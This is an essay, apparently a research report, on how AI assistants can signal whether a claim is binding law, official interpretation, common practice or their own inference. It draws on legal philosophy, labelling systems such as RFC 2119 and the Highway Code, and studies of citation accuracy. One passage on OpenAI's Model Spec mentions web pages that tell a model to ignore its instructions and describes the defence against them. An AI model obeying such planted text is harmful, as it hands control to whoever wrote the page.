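Official interpretations don't all fit into one class. Searle has a mixed category for judges and umpires, who make a factual claim and settle it at the same time. An umpire who calls a runner out may be wrong about the play, but the runner is out unless someone overturns the call. A court's holding on what a regulation means belongs in this category. The Justice Department's answer about demonstrations is close but doesn't qualify, because a judge could reject it. It is better described as an assertion from an office whose opinion carries weight, with a hint about how that office will enforce the rule.

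### A rule and the statement that it exists

Legal philosophers drew a similar line between rules and reports of them. Von Wright (1963), in *Norms Language and Truth*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, considers the sentence "You may park your car in front of my house." The speaker might be granting permission, in which case the sentence is neither true nor false, or telling a visitor about the local parking regulations, in which case he could be wrong. Von Wright calls the informative use a normative statement, and the existence of the norm makes it true.

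Asking "Why?" is the way to find the truth-ground. If the restaurant owner asks why she must not require papers, the answer "Because 28 CFR 36.302(c)(6) forbids it" gives the truth-ground. "Because anyone can buy papers online" is a reason for having such a rule, and would be just as good a reason if no government had adopted the rule. An assistant that gives only the second answer has not supported its claim that she has a duty.

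The form of a sentence is again a poor guide to whether it states a rule. Von Wright quotes the Finnish constitution of his day: "The President of the Republic assumes office on 1 March". This is a requirement for presidents, though it is worded as a description of what they do.

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen separated the norms that authorities issue from the statements legal scholars use to describe them. But he insisted that the scholars' statements also say what *ought* to happen, which puzzled many readers because "ought" doesn't seem to describe anything. In *Legal Statements*, Carpentier recounts how the English philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to make sense of this with an example. A German officer in a prison camp orders English-speaking prisoners to stand up, and an interpreter calls out "Stand up!" The interpreter uses the words of a command without giving one. An assistant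 does something similar when it turns paragraph (c)(6) into "You must not require papers." The Argentine philosopher Eugenio Bulygin objected to Hart's example on the grounds that a translation doesn't describe the original. The assistant's situation also differs in practice because its user, unlike the prisoners, can't see who gave the order.

Bulygin and his colleague Carlos Alchourrón offered a plainer account, which they call the expressive conception. On this account, a norm results from what a speaker does with the words, and it has no special kind of meaning. Bulygin links this conception to Austin's work. As Åqvist summarises their view, a norm-proposition may simply state that a legislative authority issued a certain norm. Kelsen would reply that this describes an event and leaves out the "ought". Their account is nevertheless more useful to an assistant, because it makes part of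 the question a matter of facts that can be looked up: who issued the rule, when, and whether anyone has since repealed it.

### Speaking from inside and outside a rule

A waiter who snaps at a colleague, "You can't ask her that!", accepts the rule and is using it to criticise. Hart called this an internal statement. An external statement describes a rule from an observer's position, and Carpentier distinguishes two kinds. The first records only behaviour, as in "Restaurants here rarely ask for papers", or the penalties that tend to follow. The second reports that people treat the rule as binding. In a developed legal system, the second kind requires only that officials treat the rule as binding because it meets their accepted tests of validity.

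An assistant can easily confuse a habit, a rule and a forecast of what will happen to someone who breaks the rule. "Restaurants don't ask for papers" could describe a habit or report a prohibition. "You'd probably get away with it" is a forecast. It would interest the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a man who cares only about the legal consequences he might face. Even if the forecast is accurate, the duty still exists.

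The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that much legal talk consists of detached statements, which are neither internal nor external. Suppose a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend, "You ought not eat that dish! It has meat in it!" He doesn't accept the principle himself, but he is helping her decide what to do by her own standards, not just describing what vegetarians believe. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) defines such statements as providing normative information without expressing acceptance of the hearer's point of view. Lawyers make them when they advise clients about laws they may personally dislike.

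An assistant's statement "You must not require papers" fits this description well. It states what the owner has to do from the law's point of view, without implying any opinion on whether the law is good. An assistant can therefore explain a country's blasphemy laws to someone who lives there without endorsing them.

Raz's category is disputed. According to Carpentier, Scott Shapiro holds that statements in this category only describe the legal point of view, and others read them as conditionals ("if this rule is valid, you ought to comply"). Anyone who thinks a "valid" rule is simply one that belongs to a legal system doesn't need the category. An assistant need not choose between these analyses, because none of them makes the speaker the source of the duty, but it needs to name the point of view with words such as "under the ADA" or "by the training programme's rules".

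### Marking the source, and the trouble with "must"

English speakers can leave out how they know something, and to show it they have to add a phrase such as "according to" or "so it seems". Some other languages mark it in their grammar, which linguists call evidentiality. In Cuzco Quechua, spoken in Peru, a speaker can add one ending to "it is raining" if she sees the rain, another if somebody told her and a third if she is guessing. She can use the hearsay ending without believing what she passes on, much like someone making a detached statement. Turkish has a past-tense ending for events the speaker did not witness, but it covers both hearsay and inference, so it would not show a user whether an assistant was repeating a source or drawing its own conclusion.

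Even a perfect evidential system would not show a claim's authority or whom it binds, because it marks only where the information came from. A Quechua speaker could use the same hearsay ending to report a rumour or a statute.

The English word "must" is especially troublesome because it sounds authoritative when it states a duty but often marks an inference when it is used about facts. "The dog must be trained" can state a legal condition for counting as a service animal, or it can be a guess about a dog lying calmly under a busy table. When "must" marks an inference, it usually signals that the speaker lacks direct evidence. A person standing in the rain says "It's raining", while someone indoors who sees wet umbrellas says "It must be raining."

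Von Wright describes a further use, in which "must" expresses a necessary means to an end: "If the hut is to be habitable it must be heated." Nobody has ordered anyone to heat the hut. Advice often takes this form without the "if" clause. An assistant that tells the restaurant owner "You must write down what the customer said" may mean only that a record would help if the customer complains. Without that condition, the owner will probably take it for a legal duty. An assistant can easily overstate a claim's status this way, and corpus studies of modal verbs can look for such cases.

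### When a chatbot speaks for an organisation

An assistant cannot make rules unless an organisation puts it in a position to do so. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about fares. If a shop's chatbot says "You may return this within 60 days", the shop may have to honour that, but a general assistant that writes the same sentence is only reporting the shop's terms.

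Philosophers call speech on another's behalf proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss an example from Philip Nickel in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. They also discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines with the department's implicit endorsement. If the law allows the department to delegate that power, the system's notice would be a declaration in Searle's sense, and the driver would owe the money.

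This account doesn't extend far. Williams and Bayne point out that a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal, the person or body whose assertion it would be. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise a difficulty even when there is a clear principal. A proxy who reads from a script only relays the principal's words, but one who chooses the words makes its own claims about what the principal thinks, and so must be capable of making claims. A company's chatbot that composes its own sentences looks more like the second kind of proxy, so a customer has reason to ask whether it is quoting the company's policy or paraphrasing it.

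### Whether a language model asserts anything

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to think chatbots do make assertions. Developers train them to produce true and informative sentences, so informing people is arguably their function. Their outputs also seem to come in different modes, since people complain of "hallucination" when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, but not when it invents one for a short story they asked for. And chatbots often defend a claim when challenged, give reasons for it and withdraw it if someone shows it is unsupported.

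Critics doubt that chatbots meet the apparent requirements for assertion, which include understanding one's sentences, having beliefs and intentions, and being able to keep track of what the listener thinks. Butlin and Viebahn add that a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it. Others must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They think that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, but that current ones fail the third because nothing is in a chatbot's interest. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer that lets users report errors and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and denies that the models' sentences mean anything, though it accepts that readers can gain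 true beliefs and even knowledge from them.

Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Williams and Bayne object that this puts chatbots on a level with calculators, and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day only partly grasps what asserting involves, but she is doing more than making noise. On this view, the requirements that chatbots don't fully meet come in degrees. A blind person can partly understand "red", for example, and researchers found internal activity in two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted that activity, the models treated false statements as true. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. Marsili thinks the answer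 depends on the conception of assertion, since machine utterances satisfy some conceptions better than others. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over language and cognition, so a settlement seems unlikely soon.

The restaurant owner can check a report of the regulation by reading paragraph (c)(6), whether or not the assistant asserted anything. The accountability objection matters more for the assistant's own inferences. When a solicitor says "In my opinion, you're covered", her reputation gives the client some reason to rely on that opinion. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, an assistant's "I believe you're covered" has no such backing, and the user has to rely on the reasoning and on whatever she knows of the assistant's record. The assistant should therefore show its reasoning.

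### Wording for each kind of claim

To report a *binding rule*, an assistant should name the source that makes it binding and the people it covers, as in "28 CFR 36.302(c)(6) forbids restaurants to require papers for a service dog." It can also say "Under federal law, you must not require papers," because the opening words identify the law behind "must not." Once the assistant has named the rule, it can simply say "you must not."

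A sentence about an *official interpretation* should have the office as its subject and a verb of opinion, as in "The Justice Department reads the regulation as ruling out demonstrations too." "Clarifies", "confirms" and "points out" are riskier because they imply that the reading is correct. "Held" is appropriate when a court has decided the point.

For *common practice*, the assistant should say who does it and roughly how often, as in "Many handlers put vests on their dogs." Without those details, "Service dogs wear vests" has the same form as the Finnish sentence about the president. "You're supposed to" is worse, because people use it for law, etiquette and habit.

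An assistant that states its own inference needs to give the premises and use a word that marks the step, such as "so". It could tell the owner of the café with the $10 pet charge, "Paragraph (c)(8) bans surcharges for service animals, so you can't charge this customer the $10." The owner can check the premise and see that the last clause is a conclusion. That conclusion needs no hedge, but a guess that a calm dog is trained does. "It's probably trained, given how it's behaving" is better than "It must be trained", because "must" is also used to state duties.

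Advice and predictions also need wording that doesn't make them sound like duties. "I would write down what she told you, in case she complains" gives the reason for the advice, and "The Department might investigate" shows that the Department decides whether to investigate.

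## Labels that agencies, standards bodies and professions already use

Many institutions already mark the status of what they publish. Internet standards put MUST in capitals, medical guidelines grade their evidence, and Wikipedia places a banner at the top of its policies. A label may show a statement's force, its source, the evidence behind it or the writer's confidence in it. It may cover a whole document, a section or a single sentence, and the person who assigns it doesn't always have the power to make the rule. Many of these systems fail when someone quotes a sentence outside its original document.

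### MUST, SHOULD and MAY in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical documents, called RFCs, that let computers made by different companies exchange data. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, known as RFC 2119, defined the words that RFCs use for requirements:

- MUST, REQUIRED and SHALL mark an absolute requirement of the specification, and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition.
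- SHOULD and RECOMMENDED mean that an engineer may have valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first.
- MAY and OPTIONAL mark an item that is truly optional. A product that leaves it out MUST still be able to work with one that includes it.

SHOULD is therefore stronger than an everyday "should", since anyone who departs from it needs a reason. Bradner noted only that these words are "often" capitalised, so readers couldn't tell whether a lower-case "must" had its defined meaning. Twenty years later, Leiba (2017) clarified in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174) that the words have their defined meanings only in capitals and are otherwise ordinary English.

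A sentence without a key word can still be normative, meaning that a product has to satisfy it to conform. The IESG (2025), the steering group that approves RFCs, gives the example "The client sends a CR and LF after a command." This sentence states a requirement by describing what the client does, like the Finnish constitution's sentence about the president.

The force of a MUST also depends on the document it appears in, as Bradner warned. In an experimental RFC, it is a requirement of an experiment. Even in a full standard, it is only a condition a product has to meet to conform, and no law requires companies to make conforming products.

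Authors assign the key words themselves, and the IESG complains that some use SHOULD to express a preference or to avoid committing to MUST. It wants them to explain what happens to a reader who ignores the advice. The IESG does not expect the RFC Editor, which prepares the documents for publication, to catch misuse. However, a post on an IETF mailing list, *Re: Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*, reports that reviewers commonly ask authors which exceptions they have in mind.

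### "Shall" and "should" in ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. In the 2004 edition of their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2004), "should" marks one possibility as "particularly suitable" without excluding others, or a course of action as preferred but not necessarily required. Later editions reserve "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as a country's law. In an RFC, by contrast, MUST marks a requirement set by the document itself.

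A standard also labels its parts. Standard Norge's *Å skrive en standard* (2020), training material from the Norwegian standards body, lists the foreword, notes, examples, bibliography and some annexes as informative, meaning they help the reader but contain no requirements. The requirements are in the main text and the normative annexes. An extract can easily omit the heading that marks it as informative.

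KAN (2015), a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, argues that "should" doesn't belong in a standard used to show compliance, because users need to know exactly what to do. It would confine recommendations to guidance standards and technical reports, so the type of document would identify a recommendation, rather than the wording of each sentence. This is simpler for inspectors, but it puts advice in a different document from the requirement it would help someone meet.

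ISO tells its drafters that standards are voluntary and not on the same level as law, and forbids them to write a standard that requires compliance with the law. A contract or statute can still make a standard mandatory without changing its text.

### *The Highway Code*

*The Highway Code*, the British government's guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, uses wording to show which instructions are legally binding. Rules that use "MUST" or "MUST NOT" are legal requirements, and breaking one is a criminal offence. These rules include an abbreviated reference to the legislation that creates the offence. Breaking a rule worded with "should" or "do not" won't in itself lead to prosecution, but a court may use the breach as evidence of liability.

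Under Rule H2 of the Highway Code, drivers MUST give way to pedestrians *on* a zebra crossing and should give way to pedestrians *waiting* to cross one. The summary "give way to pedestrians at zebra crossings" would hide the fact that failing to do the first is a crime, while the second is only advice.

The rule also shows the system's limits. Its sentence "Only pedestrians may use the pavement" has no MUST, although one of the laws it cites, section 72 of the Highway Act 1835, makes riding on the pavement an offence. The rule lists its citations together at the end, so a reader can't tell which law supports which sentence.

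Others blur the distinction when they explain the Code. Driving for Better Business' *Driving for Work*, a list of myths for people who drive for work, explains the two kinds of rule correctly but then advises drivers to treat the Code "as the law it largely is". This is prudent because insurers also look at the advisory rules after a crash, but a driver who remembers only that advice won't know which breaches are crimes.

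### Nonbinding notices on US guidance

US agencies label guidance with notices such as the one below the Justice Department's answers on service dogs. One of the stricter rules, 21 CFR 10.115, requires FDA guidance to state prominently that it is not binding and to avoid mandatory words such as "shall" and "required", except when describing a requirement in a statute or regulation. The agency prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of the pages, so a reader who opens the document in the middle still sees the label.

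Government-wide rules on these notices have not lasted. Executive Order 13891, which President Trump signed in October 2019, told agencies to adopt rules requiring each guidance document to state clearly that it does not bind the public. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but did not expressly reinstate the 2019 one. The Guidance Clarity Act would require a notice on the first page by statute, but neither the 2021 nor the 2023 version of the bill became law. Whether a document has a notice has therefore depended largely on the agency.

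A notice for a whole document also doesn't show which statements it applies to. A restaurant owner who reads the notice on the Justice Department's list may reasonably think it covers the ban on demanding papers as well as the Department's view about demonstrations. The FDA partly solves this problem by restricting mandatory words in its guidance, so any "must" that remains should come from a statute or regulation.

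### Two scales in medicine and intelligence

GRADE, a method that the World Health Organization and many other bodies use to write medical guidelines, has separate labels for a recommendation and for the evidence behind it. The guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. It then labels the recommendation strong or weak (many panels prefer "conditional" to "weak"), taking into account the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs. "We recommend" usually signals a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a weak one.

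The two ratings can differ for good reasons. If a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin bleeds into the brain, GRADE's developers accept a strong recommendation to reverse the drug's effect despite low-certainty evidence, because the danger is so great. A recommendation can also be weak despite good evidence, when a drug's benefits and side effects are well known but patients differ over whether the benefits are worth the side effects.

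Guideline panels can misuse their freedom to make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Alexander and colleagues reported in 2014 that more than half of the strong recommendations in the World Health Organization guidelines they examined rested on low- or very-low-certainty evidence. Emergencies may have justified some of these, but the high share suggests that panels also call a recommendation strong because they want doctors to follow it. A strong recommendation is not binding on doctors unless a hospital, insurer or law has made it compulsory.

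Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. They must state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words of likelihood ("likely" means 55–80%) and bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst may not write "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because readers could confuse the chance of the attack with the quality of the analysis.

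The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons shows why the distinction is useful. It stated flatly that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons, but a Senate committee later found that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or weren't supported by it. The first version of the directive followed in 2007. The committee also found that analysts had shared a presumption that the weapons existed. A labelling rule can't help much with that problem, because analysts can only label assumptions they know they are making.

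### Banners and theological notes

Wikipedia's editors label the pages that govern their work. A *policy* is a widely accepted standard that editors should normally follow. A *guideline* is a generally accepted practice that they should apply with common sense and occasional exceptions. An *essay* contains the advice or opinions of one or more contributors. The community assigns each page's status by consensus, and a banner at the top of the page shows it. None of these pages is binding in the way a statute is, and under one policy, editors should ignore any rule that prevents them from improving the encyclopedia.

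When Wikipedia editors cite a page in an argument, they use an abbreviation that doesn't show the page's banner. "WP:V", which leads to the policy on verifiability, looks just like "WP:BRD", which leads to an essay about resolving disputed edits. A newcomer who doesn't follow the links can't tell that the essay is optional. Readers of an AI assistant's citations have the same problem if they don't open the sources.

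Catholic theologians developed a much finer system, called theological notes, which grades individual propositions by how firmly the Church's teaching authority supports them. Ludwig Ott's *Fundamentals of Catholic Dogma*, a seminary manual from the 1950s, prints a note after each thesis. *De fide* marks a truth of faith. "Theologically certain" marks an inference that follows from revealed doctrine but that the Church has not finally pronounced on. It ranks above "common teaching", which marks an opinion that theologians generally accept but may dispute.

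Claims about the same event can carry different notes. Ott marks the doctrine that Mary was taken up body and soul into heaven as *de fide*, but he gives the lower note of more common opinion to the claim that she died first. A claim's note can also change, as it did for the doctrine that Mary was taken up into heaven. Catholics had believed it for many centuries, but it became a dogma only in 1950, when Pope Pius XII defined it.

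Popes and councils define dogmas, but theologians assign most of the notes and sometimes disagree about them. The system also had penalties for error, called censures. The papal bull *Unigenitus* of 1713 condemned 101 propositions from a book by the French theologian Pasquier Quesnel and listed censures ranging from "offensive to pious ears" to "heretical", without matching them to individual propositions. Readers knew that the Pope had rejected all 101 but could not tell which were heresies. An assistant creates a similar problem when it ends an answer with "some of this is law and some is guidance", because readers can't tell which label applies to which claim.

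### How OpenAI labels its own instructions

AI developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and OpenAI's labels its own text by authority. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) describes the levels, from highest to lowest:

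- *Root* instructions come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- *System* instructions also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users.
- *Developer* instructions come from a company that builds an application on the model.
- *User* instructions come from the person using it.
- *Guidelines* are defaults that give way even to context. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

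Each section of OpenAI's Model Spec has an authority level, and so does each message in a conversation. Quoted text, web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default, which protects the model from a page that tells it to ignore its instructions. Commentary that isn't addressed to the model goes in separate blocks, like the informative notes in an ISO standard. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the levels are meant to provide a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults.

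OpenAI wrote the instructions and can change their labels. According to Mowshowitz, in October 2026 it moved the section on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level. The labels don't guarantee that a model obeys. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

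These levels rank instructions to the model and do not classify the claims in its answer. If a restaurant owner's assistant retrieves 28 CFR 36.302(c), the regulation binds the restaurant but has no authority over the model. An instruction can also have considerable authority over the model without any legal force, such as a developer's request for one-sentence answers.

### What developers ask about honesty and uncertainty

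The current Model Spec is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which gives a model a reason to show users which parts of an answer are optional. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

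Such principles compete with the wish for short, fluent answers. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses a version of the spec in which expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, so a user who demanded a quick yes or no could have switched it off unintentionally. A March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant aimed to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Those aims are compatible, but a model that learns to cut caveats may also cut legal facts such as "this guidance is not binding".

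Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge what it doesn't know, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even if the evidence puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. It should also avoid creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue.

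On uncertainty, both companies focus mainly on how sure the model is. Claude could be justifiably certain that the Justice Department opposes demonstrations and write "You can't ask for a demonstration". That sentence would express the right confidence about the Department's position but hide that the position is an interpretation. Anthropic's rule against false impressions arguably covers this case, though a model would have to notice the problem first. If Claude disagrees with an agency's reading of a rule, it should report the reading and give its own view separately.

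### What product citations show

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all attach links to answers that draw on the web, but the data behind these links is limited. OpenAI's web search gives developers the address and title of each cited page and the position of the citation in the answer. Anthropic's citation feature for supplied documents returns the exact passage and its location, so a user can check the wording without searching a long document.

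None of these fields records who issued the passage, whether it binds anyone or whether it is still in force. Paragraph (c)(6), the Justice Department's answers and a vest seller's advertisement all get the same kind of link. When a sentence has no link, readers can't tell whether the model inferred it or learned it in training. Anthropic lets developers give each document a title and a context note, which the model can read but cannot cite. A developer could write "Justice Department guidance, not binding" there, but somebody has to find out the document's status first.

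Google took another approach in 2023 with a button that checks an answer from its chatbot, now called Gemini, against Google Search. The button highlights a statement in one colour if the search finds similar content and in another if it finds differing content or nothing relevant. This measures agreement with the web, so "Service dogs wear vests" could easily pass because many pages show service dogs in vests.

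### What carries over to a generated answer

| System | What the label shows | Unit | Who assigns it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet standards | Force within the specification | Sentence, modified by the document | Authors, with review | SHOULD stands in for an undecided MUST |
| ISO standards | Force within the standard | Sentence and section | Drafting committees | Extracts lose the "informative" heading |
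| *The Highway Code* | Legal force and source | Sentence, with laws listed by rule | The government | Readers treat advice as law |
| US guidance notices | Lack of binding force | Document or page | The agency | The notice also covers restated law |
| GRADE | Strength and evidence | Recommendation | Guideline panel | "Strong" outruns the evidence |
| ICD 203 | Source, judgment and confidence | Statement | The analyst | Unnoticed assumptions go unlabelled |
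| Wikipedia | Community acceptance | Page | Editors, by consensus | Abbreviations hide the banner |
| Theological notes | Doctrinal authority | Proposition | Mostly theologians | Grades become detached from claims |
| Model Spec | Priority of instructions | Section or message | OpenAI | Models don't fully comply |
| Product citations | Location of a source | Passage of the answer | The model and its software | Law and advertising look alike |

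In several of these systems the labeller also decides the status. If an IETF working group wants a requirement, it can write MUST and have the document approved. An assistant has no such power, so when it labels a claim "binding", the label is another claim that may be wrong. Its best models are therefore systems in which the labeller reports someone else's authority or examines its own reasoning, such as *The Highway Code*, theological manuals and ICD 203. Parliament or a minister created the offence behind each MUST in the Code, and the Code prints the reference so that a driver can look it up. An assistant should likewise put the reference beside the claim it supports, which would avoid the confusion in Rule H2.

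AI assistants can also use separate scales, as GRADE and ICD 203 do. An assistant might say, "The regulation clearly bans this, but I'm not sure it covers your case." A single label such as "high confidence" would merge the rule's force with the doubt about whether it applies. Assistants can also follow the IESG's advice on SHOULD, because a recommendation is more informative when the user knows what could happen if she ignores it.

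Specialized vocabularies work poorly in an assistant's answers because readers don't see the definitions behind them. "Must" marks a requirement for conformity in an RFC, an outside constraint in an ISO standard and a requirement of criminal law in *The Highway Code*. The assistant has to put the meaning in plain words, for example by writing, "The standard requires this of any product that claims to conform, but no law makes you follow the standard." Notices that cover a whole answer work no better, because "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a quoted statute and a guess.

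A generated answer also needs a label for text whose status is unknown, which issuing bodies rarely need. An agency usually knows whether it meant to publish a rule or guidance, but an assistant that has retrieved three paragraphs without a heading may not be able to tell. It should then tell the user, "This comes from the Department's website, but I can't tell whether it is a rule or guidance."

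## Plain answers, citations, confidence levels or withheld advice

People who build, regulate and study AI assistants disagree about what an answer should include. Some want a plain instruction, while others want a link to a source, a confidence level, or no legal advice at all. A restaurant owner asking about a service dog at her door would get a different answer under each approach, and any of those answers could leave her unsure which parts are law.

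### Plain answers

A plain-language advocate would have the assistant tell her, "Don't ask for papers, and don't ask the dog to show what it can do." She has a customer waiting, and she should do the same thing whether the instruction about demonstrations comes from the regulation or from the Justice Department's reading of it. Explaining the difference takes time and gives her more to misunderstand. US law gives this view some support, since the Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to address the public in clear, concise and well-organised writing.

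*Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) provides the fullest evidence on plain answers in government. It examines the chatbots and other automated tools that federal agencies use to explain the law. For the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure, Blank and Osofsky surveyed the tools of every federal agency, checked the most sophisticated ones against the underlying law and interviewed officials responsible for them, but not users. The tools included Emma, a virtual assistant for immigration questions that had responded to more than 35 million inquiries from more than 11 million people; the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS); and the Education Department's Aidan, which answered questions about student loans.

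The officials said they kept answers simple because many people won't read complex legal requirements and their agencies lacked the staff to explain the law to each person. In early 2022, a caller to the IRS had about a one-in-nine chance of getting through. Without a simple answer, someone who can't afford a lawyer would often get none. The officials also thought that the tools helped accountants and lawyers and let an agency state its views openly.

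*Simplexity*, a chapter of Blank and Osofsky's later book (2025), describes the problem with this approach. Simplexity occurs when the government explains the law in simple terms without simplifying the law itself or telling people how complicated it is. Blank and Osofsky think automated tools make this worse, because people expect an online tool to be even simpler than a printed guide.

Aidan's answer about cancelling a student loan, for example, listed grounds for discharging a loan, including school closure, disability, bankruptcy and death. It did not mention that a bankruptcy court will normally discharge a student loan only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a statutory condition that many borrowers have found hard to meet. A borrower who read only that answer could go through bankruptcy and still owe the money.

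The tools that Blank and Osofsky studied sometimes presented unsettled law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation or left out exceptions. The IRS tool's simplifications sometimes favoured taxpayers and sometimes disadvantaged them. The tools gave users little or no notice of which laws an answer relied on or how little legal authority it had, and no agency published an archive of the changes it made. Officials replied that the information was correct and that people did not or could not rely on it. Blank and Osofsky argue that most people have nothing else to rely on, so the guidance binds them in practice. The companies in Parrillo's study followed guidance because they feared the regulator, but a taxpayer using a chatbot may follow it because she doesn't know other views exist.

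In *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, Lawsky explains why the officials were so confident. The tools did not use large language models. They selected from text that staff had already written, so Lawsky describes their output as "chopped-up" guidance. If the original publication is accurate, an excerpt from it may be irrelevant to the user but it isn't wrong. That defence doesn't cover an assistant that composes its own sentences, because it can turn an accurate document's "the Department interprets" into "the law requires".

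Lawsky's larger worry is that a conversational tool seems to give personal advice. She compares it to ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrased a user's remarks as questions. People who knew it was a machine still insisted that it understood them. Users of an agency's chatbot may likewise think they have received advice on their own case when they have not. Agencies judge these tools largely by user satisfaction. Lawsky suspects that users prefer the simplest and most colloquial answers, in which case their ratings would reward simplexity.

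Defenders of plain answers can reply that a claim's status can be stated in simple language. "The law bans asking for papers. The Justice Department says not to ask for a demonstration either" is about as easy to read as the bare instruction. Blank and Osofsky want to keep the tools and improve them. They recommend that agencies date each statement, warn users when the formal law is unsettled or contradicts the tool's answer, and let people cite reasonable reliance on a tool as a defence against penalties. In June 2022 the Administrative Conference adopted twenty recommendations based on their report.

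The proposal about penalties would make a plain answer safer to follow by changing its legal effect, much as French law protects taxpayers who follow the tax administration's published interpretation of the law. Only a government can offer that protection, so a company that sells a general-purpose assistant has more reason to tell users what each instruction is based on.

### Citations

People who favour citations think users shouldn't have to trust an assistant's account of the law. If each statement links to a source that supports it, a practice called attribution, the owner or her lawyer can read the source and decide.

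Researchers have worked out ways to score this automatically. A widely used method comes from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). It computes two figures, and a separate model decides whether one text supports another:

- *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A statement without a citation scores zero.
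- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that do some work. A citation fails if the passages cited for the statement don't fully support it. It also fails if its own passage can't support the statement alone and the other passages can do so without it.

An assistant's answer to the restaurant owner might score as follows, assuming that the vest seller's page states that service dogs wear vests:

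| Statement | Cited passages | Supported? | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants may not require papers. | Paragraph (c)(6) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Staff may not make the dog demonstrate its task. | The Department's seventh answer; paragraph (c)(6) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Service dogs wear vests. | A vest seller's page | Yes | 1 of 1 |

Recall is 3/3 (100%) and precision is 3/4 (75%). The answer loses marks only because it cites paragraph (c)(6) for the ban on demonstrations, which that paragraph doesn't mention. The citation also makes the Department's interpretation look like part of the regulation, so the score happens to penalise an error about the claim's status. Without that citation, the answer would score 100% on both measures but still present a binding rule, an official interpretation and a sales claim in the same way.

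Commercial products have also given answers that their sources don't fully support. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The tools retrieved legal documents before answering, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and found that the tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions.

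Some of the errors were about whether a rule was still binding. When asked about abortion restrictions, one tool applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case and did adopt that test, so a reader who checked the citation would have found apparent support for a rule that was no longer law. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages describe earlier versions, but an outdated citation can still mislead readers in the same way.

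*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) provides newer evidence on models that have no documents to search. It tested 21 models on about 24,000 questions built from 1,000 US court opinions. In one task, a model read a description of a legal problem and had to name the authorities that the court had cited. Each answer received an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's citations that were on the court's list with the share of the court's list that the model found. If the court cited ten cases and a model named ten, one of which matched, the score would be 10 out of 100. The highest average score was 6.8, by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

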